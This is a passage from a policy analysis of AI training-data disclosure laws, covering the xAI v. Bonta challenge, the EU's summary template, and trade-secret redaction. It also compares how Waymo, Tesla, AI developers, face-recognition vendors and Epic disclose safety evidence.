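xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, late in 2025. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes its complaint as saying that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claims that the law takes its property, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

The first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Trade secrets can count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case. xAI makes the claim in two forms.

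xAI's stronger claim is that the law is a per se taking, meaning that it appropriates the company's secrets outright. This doctrine usually applies to physical property, as when a government builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won such a claim over trade secrets. xAI would have to show that the summary itself contains a secret, because giving competitors clues to one is not enough. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. That argument is weaker for systems released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

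In the more conventional form, a regulatory taking, xAI says the law interferes so much with its property that California should have to pay. Courts weigh three things in such cases:

1. How much money the company would lose. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would cost xAI much, though outsiders can't judge the value of secrets they haven't seen.
2. What the public gains. A summary could help people assess a model's biases, gaps in its knowledge, and the risk of poisoned or contaminated data. Hattingh concedes that these benefits are less obvious than those of a food label, and that showing the information only to regulators might achieve some of them.
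3. Whether the company reasonably expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. xAI says it learned of the proposed rules only a year after it started operating. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was then so new that no developer could count on escaping it, and that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides.

The second claim relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

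| Test | What California has to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a law that advances it without restricting much more speech than necessary | The district court, on the early evidence |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about advertising | The required statements are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Several groups supporting California |

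The two easier tests apply to commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the non-profit filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to a list of ingredients. The law does not require a company to hand over its datasets, identify its algorithms or reveal its source code. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed test, on the grounds that accurate information helps people choose between products.

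xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague. This has some merit, because California has not defined "high-level summary" or published guidance on how much detail is enough, so it is unclear whether five paragraphs satisfy the law. But the claim is in some tension with xAI's first. If the law allows a very general summary, xAI can probably comply without revealing a secret. California has the opposite problem, because the less detail it says it wants, the harder it is to explain how the public benefits.

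### The injunction and the appeal

xAI asked the district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He later paused the case so that xAI could appeal.

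In its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, xAI again asked for strict scrutiny. California replied that xAI had not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. It also argued that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI answered in September that rivals could use even a partial account of its sources to work out which data to collect.

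The appeals court heard both sides on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional claims could take much longer to resolve.

### Does a list of sources help rivals?

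An example can test xAI's argument about partial lists. Suppose 100 archives might improve a model, but only ten are worth having, and a rival would spend $1 million to license and try each one. The rival would like to know which ten the leading company uses.

| What the leader publishes | Archives the rival has to try | The rival's saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Data from third parties" | 100 | None |
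| "Legal and medical archives", which describes 30 of the 100, including all ten useful ones | 30 | $70 million |
| The names of the ten | 10 | $90 million |

xAI is right that a description can be valuable to rivals even if it names no dataset. But the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published resemble the first row, and California has not announced any action against them. Hattingh makes a similar point about methods. A company that has invented a better way to filter data can say that it filters its data without revealing how.

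The rival saves nothing if the owners of the ten archives have licensed them exclusively to the leader. A list of sources therefore gives away the most when the data are available to anyone who thinks of looking for them. Everyone knows that xAI has the posts on X, but that doesn't give competitors access to them. According to Hattingh, xAI claims that its secret lies in its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them, which is research know-how. The best-known legal defence of secret training data is thus mostly a defence of this know-how, and a company without any exclusive data could make it just as well.

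xAI's other conduct also weakens its case. It has published summaries under the EU's rules for two of its models, Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice. Facts in those documents are already public, so California can't destroy their secrecy by requiring them again. In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which suggests that it objects to state regulation of AI more broadly.

### The EU's template

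Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers of new models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. California lets each company choose its own format, but the EU has a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the form requires more detail about some kinds of data than others to protect trade secrets.

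| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Pages scraped from the web | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the types of content, and a summary of the most important domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
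| User data | A general description of the products that supplied them |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated them, if those are on the market |

The form also requires developers to report the total amount of text, images, audio and video, but only as one of three very broad ranges. They don't have to reveal the mix of sources.

The template requires the least detail about the data most likely to give a company an advantage. The Commission's reason is that rights holders who sign a licence already know about it. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect copyright, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who didn't sign the licence and may want to know whether a private archive contained errors or planted text.

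The rule on scraped pages is stricter as written. According to a footnote in the Commission's notice, the form requires companies to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or for smaller companies the top 5% or top 1,000. But the main text describes this as a summary in "narrative form". OpenAI gave types of website without naming any, as if the main text overrode the footnote.

OpenAI's EU summary is still much more useful than its Californian one. In it, OpenAI discloses that it generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models, some from other companies. A model can pick up preferences from another model's outputs even when the text looks harmless, so a researcher who finds odd behaviour in Astra now knows to check those three earlier models for it.

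Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla have developed a way to grade these documents, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Their method checks 242 details and gives each summary two grades. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the summary is. The usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find it, understand it and use it to exercise their rights. In January 2026 the researchers could find only five summaries, none from a major developer. They publish their grades on AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now lists 80 summaries.

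| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Bria, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

Google and xAI, which own large consumer platforms, get grades no lower than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If exclusive data made companies write vaguer summaries, the grades would probably reflect it. But the grades measure the quality of a document that follows a common template, so they could fail to show differences in how much companies withhold about their private data.

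Counting missing summaries makes Google's record look worse. The researchers could not find summaries for 46 models that they think need one, and 14 of these are Google's. The list is preliminary. It also includes four models from IBM, which has the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so some of the gaps may be due to poor paperwork.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers over their summaries, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office is investigating compliance, and the result could show whether OpenAI's reading of the rule on domain names is acceptable.

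### Redacting safety frameworks

Unlike AB 2013, two other state laws let companies leave trade secrets out of the documents they must publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks explain how a company tests for and manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

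SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined both laws while they were still bills, along with similar bills in Michigan and Illinois. He identified two ways redaction could defeat them. In the first, a company has a genuine secret that the public needs to know. For example, it might invent an efficient safety test that a rival could copy from a one-sentence description. If it redacted the whole procedure, readers couldn't tell whether the test was any good.

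A company could also redact information that only arguably counts as a secret, when its real reason is to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. Usually nobody tests such a claim until it reaches court. As of September 2025, New York's bill let the state's attorney general and homeland security division ask for an unredacted framework, but California's bill gave its attorney general no such power. None of the four bills had a procedure for challenging a redaction.

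Broad exemptions might also make stricter laws harder to pass later. Under *Monsanto*, a company has a stronger claim to compensation if the government led it to expect secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect to keep its ingredients secret because the law had traditionally allowed it. Hattingh worries that AI companies could use today's exemptions to make the same argument.

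There is still a good case for allowing redactions. Some details of a safety test could help an attacker, and a company that spends money on a better test has a fair interest in stopping rivals from copying it for free. The exemption also makes the laws easier to defend in court. Hattingh's later commentary on xAI gives it as one reason SB 53 and the RAISE Act should survive challenges more easily than AB 2013.

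Forbidding redaction might not produce more information, because the company decides how much to write. AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption, and the companies responded with summaries too general to need redacting. Unlike a redaction, a vague summary doesn't show readers where information is missing.

Hattingh proposes keeping the exemption but limiting it. A company could not use trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though it could still cite security. It would also send its redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. American rules on hazardous chemicals already work similarly. Illinois will instead require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

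### Rivals or lawsuits?

Fear of copyright lawsuits could also explain why companies hide their sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its training data, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million pirated books. At that rate, a summary that helped the owners of another 10,000 books prove their case would cost a company $30 million. The penalty for breaking AB 2013 would probably be at most $2,500 per violation.

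Trade-secret law doesn't protect information merely because it would help a plaintiff, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to say it is worried about rivals. Its stated reasons for secrecy are therefore weak evidence of its motives. How it treats different kinds of data would be more informative.

| Kind of data | A company that fears rivals will | A company that fears lawsuits will |
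|---|---|---|
| Well-known public collections of copyrighted books | Name them | Hide them |
| Exclusive archives with clear permission | Hide them | Name them |
| Well-known public collections that are free to use | Name them | Name them |
| Exclusive data with disputed rights | Hide them | Hide them |

The first two rows distinguish between the motives. Anthropic's California summary belongs in the first because it doesn't mention the pirated books. Competitors could already find those collections online, so naming them would have told them little. But the court case had already made Anthropic's use of them public, so the omission may have been due to carelessness or embarrassment.

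In an older example, OpenAI published the proportions of GPT-3's data mix in 2020 and named Common Crawl and Wikipedia as sources, but identified two collections of books only as Books1 and Books2. If the company had been afraid of rivals, it would have had more reason to hide the proportions than the names.

In December 2025 Mark Gray, a copyright lawyer at OpenAI, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data (Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). If a developer told a novelist that its model was trained on her book, rivals would learn almost nothing, but the information would help her to sue. Answering millions of such requests could also be expensive, so liability is not the only possible reason for OpenAI's position.

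In a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said that the likelihood it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Courts can keep such information from competitors, and some have let plaintiffs inspect training data under strict conditions, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation for an incomplete list. But Meta may have had trouble finding individual magazines in a huge dataset.

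The EU grades also fit the liability explanation. Pleias, which trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, and Bria, which trains on licensed images, both get high grades. Midjourney, which several film studios have sued, is near the bottom. Bria's case is especially relevant because a rival can't freely copy licensed images. But Pleias and Bria also advertise that they have permission to use their data, and a detailed summary supports that marketing.

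A definitive court ruling that training on copyrighted works is legal could provide better evidence. Companies that had feared lawsuits should then start naming their public sources, while those that had feared rivals should disclose no more than before. A researcher could compare developers that rely mostly on public data with those that rely on exclusive data, before and after the ruling, much as accounting researchers have done with trade-secrets law.

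What a company lets confidential auditors see could also indicate whether it is worried about rivals or lawsuits. An auditor's promise of secrecy protects the company from rivals, but a court can still order the auditor to hand over documents. A company that shows auditors everything except a list of sources is therefore more likely to be worried about lawsuits. If so, stronger trade secret protection would not make it more open, but protecting auditors' records from use in copyright cases might, though copyright holders would have good reason to object.

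### Do data summaries help safety?

Even an honest and complete summary may not give a safety researcher the information they need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies behind laws such as AB 2013: that disclosing the required facts will achieve the law's aims, that companies will report those facts accurately, and that publication will change how companies behave.

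Shen and colleagues matched common aims of disclosing training data to the least disclosure that would achieve them. A description, which is all AB 2013 requires, is enough to find out whether a company says it removed test questions from its data. To check whether particular questions are in the data, an auditor needs at least a tool that shows whether a given passage is there. Judging whether the data represent the population fairly requires a large random sample or the whole dataset.

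A tool that answers only whether a given text is in the training data would let an auditor exclude test questions the model had trained on, without the company handing over the dataset. Someone with unlimited queries might still work out which archives the dataset contained, so the company would want to limit who could use the tool and how often.

The tool could also give misleading answers. If the developer searched only for exact matches, it could miss a paraphrase or translation of a test question, even if the model had learned the answer from it. A model can also reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage, by piecing together fragments. An auditor would need to know how the company defined a match before trusting the tool's results.

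The second assumption is doubtful even for food labels, which often serve as the model for AI transparency laws. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, which laboratories can measure, because nobody can reliably verify a claim about trillions of tokens by questioning the finished model. AB 2013 also does not put any agency in charge of checking.

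Publication may also fail to change what companies do. When US law began to require labels for sesame, a common allergen, some food makers added sesame to more products because declaring it carried little risk. An AI developer could similarly state that its data "may" include personal information or copyrighted work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, without changing its practices. Customers can't easily punish this if every capable model comes with the same statement.

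Shen and colleagues deal mainly with privacy, copyright and data quality. They say little about dangerous capabilities or planted triggers, but their argument applies at least as strongly to those. They also note that a developer can correct for flawed data later in training, so the quality of a dataset does not by itself determine the quality of the model. A safety researcher would have to examine the data and test the model, and a summary does not allow them to do either.

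## When does exclusive data make a firm more open?

A firm whose private data show that its product is safe has evidence that no rival can produce, but the evidence helps the firm only if other people see it. The threshold model of disclosure predicts that such a firm will disclose the evidence if it can prove its product is safe without revealing much else. Self-driving cars offer a good test, because Waymo and Tesla both hold enormous driving records and treat them very differently.

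### Waymo publishes its crashes and its mileage

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same five areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
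|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from state crash and mileage records, which Waymo weights towards the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, as the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If it divided the police figure by 0.68, the reduction would still be about 74% without the correction.

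Waymo acknowledges that its comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, that none of the cities gets much snow, and that there are too few miles to judge deaths separately. The benefit also varies by crash type, with 95% fewer crashes that set off an airbag at intersections but only 41% fewer in rear-end collisions.

The company's publicity is less careful. When it announced the results, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. On the data page, 841 is an estimate of avoided crashes, and it would be closer to 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

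Outsiders can repeat most of the analysis. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage by small map area and a list of its crashes, each with the number of the report Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures, which NHTSA doesn't collect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's mileage to price insurance for driverless cars. It also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, but claims are at least a different kind of record from a company's own crash reports.

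According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. Few other operators publish mileage, so Jang compared the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show which cars crash more often.

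Jang's work also reveals a weakness in the federal reports, in which operators describe their own crashes. The operator's description didn't mention the airbag in at least 18% of the crashes where one deployed. When Jang had an AI model read the descriptions, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the points of contact showed that it was. Anyone who relies on the descriptions alone may therefore blame the automated car too rarely.

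Waymo is much less open about how its cars work. In 2021 it applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, and someone then requested the application under the state's public-records law. Waymo released parts of it and sued in January 2022 to keep the rest secret. According to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the disputed passages described how the cars carry out driving tasks and work with support staff, along with business processes that had taken Waymo years to develop. Techwire reported that Waymo also wanted to hide descriptions of crashes. The judge sided with Waymo in a tentative ruling that February, but nobody had argued for releasing the passages, because the DMV didn't oppose Waymo and the person who had requested the documents never appeared.

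Waymo publishes its results in detail but withholds nearly all of the underlying driving data and much of its know-how. In 2019 it gave researchers a free sample of its recordings for non-commercial use, but the first release contained 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours.

### Tesla publishes totals

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's figure of 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. FSD has covered far more miles than Waymo, but Reuters (2026) found that Tesla publishes only headline claims and keeps the underlying crash data secret.

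Tesla's executives said in 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the company had compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the factor fell from ten to about three. That figure still overstates the difference, because Tesla's cars are 4.1 years old on average, against 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla also leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after the system switches off, whereas the federal reporting rule covers 30 seconds.

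In its methodology, Tesla defends the towing database as the closest match to the severity of the crashes it tracks. It considers comparing Teslas with and without FSD more valid than comparing them with the national average, which is reasonable because it removes the difference in age. Koopman nevertheless dismisses Tesla's report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

Accurate totals can mislead if drivers choose when to use a system. Suppose that driver assistance makes no difference to safety, and that every car has one crash per million miles on highways and four in cities. If 80% of assisted driving is on highways but only 40% of other driving is, the crash rates per million miles will be

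assisted: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

unassisted: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8

The assisted cars look 43% safer although the system has achieved nothing.

Tesla disclosed much more when it wanted permission to sell FSD in Europe. Its online dashboard, *Article 39*, separates crashes by road type, which deals with the problem in this example. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla acknowledges there that it could not account for weather, traffic or time of day, so drivers may still be choosing FSD when conditions are easier. European rules required evidence of safety for an exemption, which probably explains the extra detail. But the Dutch file on the system is sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

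### What Tesla removes from crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of them and also hides the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions.

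Electrek, a news site that often criticises Tesla, compares the time, place and vehicle in each federal report with local news. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that police and reporters had described without mentioning driver assistance. In one, a 23-year-old man in Clute, Texas, died after his car left the road, and the federal report shows that driver assistance was engaged at 104 miles an hour. This doesn't prove the system caused the crash. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla's high total is partly due to how much people use its software.

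The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing details. Tesla objected that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, The Drive reported. In April 2026 a federal judge accepted that releasing the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm, but was not persuaded that releasing the data on where the system was meant to operate would (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)).

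Tesla's argument is partly convincing, because a rival that saw crashes sorted by software version could learn how quickly the system was improving and where it still failed. But other carmakers publish the same descriptions, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the details as easily as a competitor. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older system, although Tesla has appealed.

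Tesla also keeps its correspondence with the regulator private. When it responded to one investigation, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". In September 2026 NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency sent 21 questions, and the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Officials can read what the public can't, but NHTSA (2025) told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* that the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

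### Results, rules or business model?

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to hide every crash description, but in May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions for its taxi service. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most of the crashes were not the system's fault, and in several another vehicle had run into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator took over and drove the car into a fence or a barricade. Tesla had mostly been hiding reassuring information, so bad results can't be the whole reason for its secrecy.

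Federal rules aren't the reason for the difference between the companies either, because both must report their crashes and neither has to report its mileage. In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked why the agency lets Tesla remove so much information. If NHTSA adopted their proposal, Tesla would have to publish much of what Waymo now offers voluntarily.

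The business model seems a better explanation. Waymo needs officials to let it into each new city and passengers to get into a car without a driver, and it can't blame a driver for a crash. Tesla sells FSD to owners who remain legally responsible for the car, so it can sell it without convincing a regulator that the system drives safely on its own. Tesla's taxis are closer to Waymo's business, and their crash descriptions are now public, while those for customers' cars are still hidden. Tesla holds both sets of records, so its data advantage can't account for the difference. The contrast isn't conclusive, though, because it is easier to be open about 17 mostly minor crashes than about thousands that include deaths.

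### AI companies study their own users

Chatbot developers have equally exclusive data in their users' conversations, and have begun to publish research on it. Anthropic started its Economic Index in February 2025 with a study of about a million conversations with its model Claude. Claude sorted the conversations by type of work, and 37% concerned software or mathematical jobs. People used the model to assist them in 57% of conversations and to do a task for them in 43%.

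Anthropic chose the questions, and it releases tables of results but not the conversations. Economists outside the company can combine the tables with data on wages or employment. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but not whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly. They also can't study anything the tables omit, such as how often people followed bad medical advice.

OpenAI published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025, with an outside economist, David Deming of Harvard, among its authors. They used automated classifiers on more than a million conversations so that nobody had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year, while only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Again, nobody could repeat the analysis without OpenAI's permission. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere had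 earlier built WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for their records. However, volunteers who know that strangers will read their messages may behave differently.

These studies make the products look useful and don't reveal much that would help a rival build a better model. Studies of distress are a harder test of openness. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on whether chatbots affect loneliness. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and MIT ran a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may have used it more. Another university could repeat the trial with its own participants, but only OpenAI has the data to repeat the larger analysis.

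In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI didn't have to publish these numbers, and no competitor could have obtained them. But two months earlier the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company. OpenAI released the numbers while announcing that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations.

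Outsiders couldn't check the prevalence or the improvement that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had defined the warning signs and built the tools to detect them, and it warned that such rare events are hard to measure. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians, but when they graded the model's answers, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* that the company had given no rates for earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing.

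Staff may have more trouble publishing some findings than others. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked on *How People Use ChatGPT*, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that their team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research.

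### Why face-recognition companies submit to tests

Companies that sell face recognition can prove their software's accuracy without releasing the photographs they train it on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, has tested such software since 2000 and has accepted new entries continuously since 2017. A developer submits a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing its source code. NIST tests the program on its own computers, using visa photographs, police mugshots and other images that the developer never sees, and publishes the results under the developer's name.

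Participation in NIST's tests is free and voluntary, and the results can be unfavorable. In 2019 NIST's Patrick Grother and colleagues compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When the software checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

Developers still take part because customers want the results. Government agencies consult NIST's rankings when they buy, and companies near the top advertise their position. Some laws now require a good score. Virginia's 2022 law on police use of face recognition, for example, requires at least 98% accuracy in a relevant NIST test and little variation between demographic groups. A company that stays away loses business, whereas an AI developer that doesn't disclose its training data usually doesn't.

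Clearview AI, which holds billions of scraped photographs, shows how demand for proof can make a secretive firm with exclusive data more open. Police had used its software for years, amid complaints that nobody independent had tested it, before it entered NIST's tests in 2021. It ranked among the most accurate, and the company publicised the result. NIST tested the matching software on other photographs, so Clearview didn't have to hand over its database. The test didn't cover whether the company had collected its pictures lawfully or how often police arrested the wrong person.

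Amazon was missing from NIST's 2019 comparison, although it was selling face recognition to police at the time. It said its software ran as a cloud service and didn't fit the test. That may have been true, but Amazon was also disputing research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who had found that its software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 31% of the time. Companies that enter can choose which version to submit, and it may not be the one their customers use.

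### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic hospital records, had favourable private evidence about its sepsis model but didn't offer that evidence for outside testing. The model scores patients and is meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little published evidence that it worked.

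The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scoring would achieve 0.5. Epic gave hospitals figures of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Of those alerts, 12% were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

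Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to adjust the threshold to their own patients. The company may have reported its results honestly, since it defined the onset of sepsis differently and tested the model at different hospitals. But the model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so a case that a doctor had already recognised could count as a success.

Wong and colleagues didn't need Epic's training data, because the university had its own patients' records. Many hospitals could have run the same test before they bought the model. According to *STAT*, a medical news outlet, Epic had offered them financial incentives to adopt its algorithms. Having an easy test that protects the developer's data is evidently not enough to produce openness if buyers don't insist on the test.

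Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it. Each hospital may now have a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

Tests of the original version continued, with mixed results. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others. Even a mediocre prediction can evidently be useful if it prompts staff to act. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at Michigan found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital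 stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A developer could truthfully publish only the 87% figure.

A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required suppliers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their prediction models. At the end of that year, the US health department proposed dropping the requirement, saying it burdened developers.

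### When openness followed

These cases suggest three conditions that favour openness.

| Case | Results | Who demanded proof | Did proof expose valuable data? | What the firm disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Very favourable | Cities, state officials and passengers | No | Mileage and a list of crashes |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Favourable by its own account | European regulators | Crash descriptions might | Totals, and more detail for Europe |
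| Face-recognition vendors | Mixed | Government buyers and some laws | No | Software for NIST to test |
| OpenAI's figures on distress | Worrying, with a reported improvement | Bereaved families and the press | No | Percentages |
| Epic's original sepsis model | Favourable by its own account | Few buyers | No | Summary figures for customers |

Demand for proof seems to matter most. Epic had favourable results and could have allowed tests without exposing its data, but it volunteered little while hospitals kept buying. Face-recognition companies entered tests because customers used the results, even though the tests embarrassed many of the companies. Good results are still likely to help, since Waymo would have had much less reason to publish its mileage if its cars crashed as often as people do. These five cases can't show how much each condition contributes. They were chosen because they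 are well documented, which may have excluded firms with terrible results.

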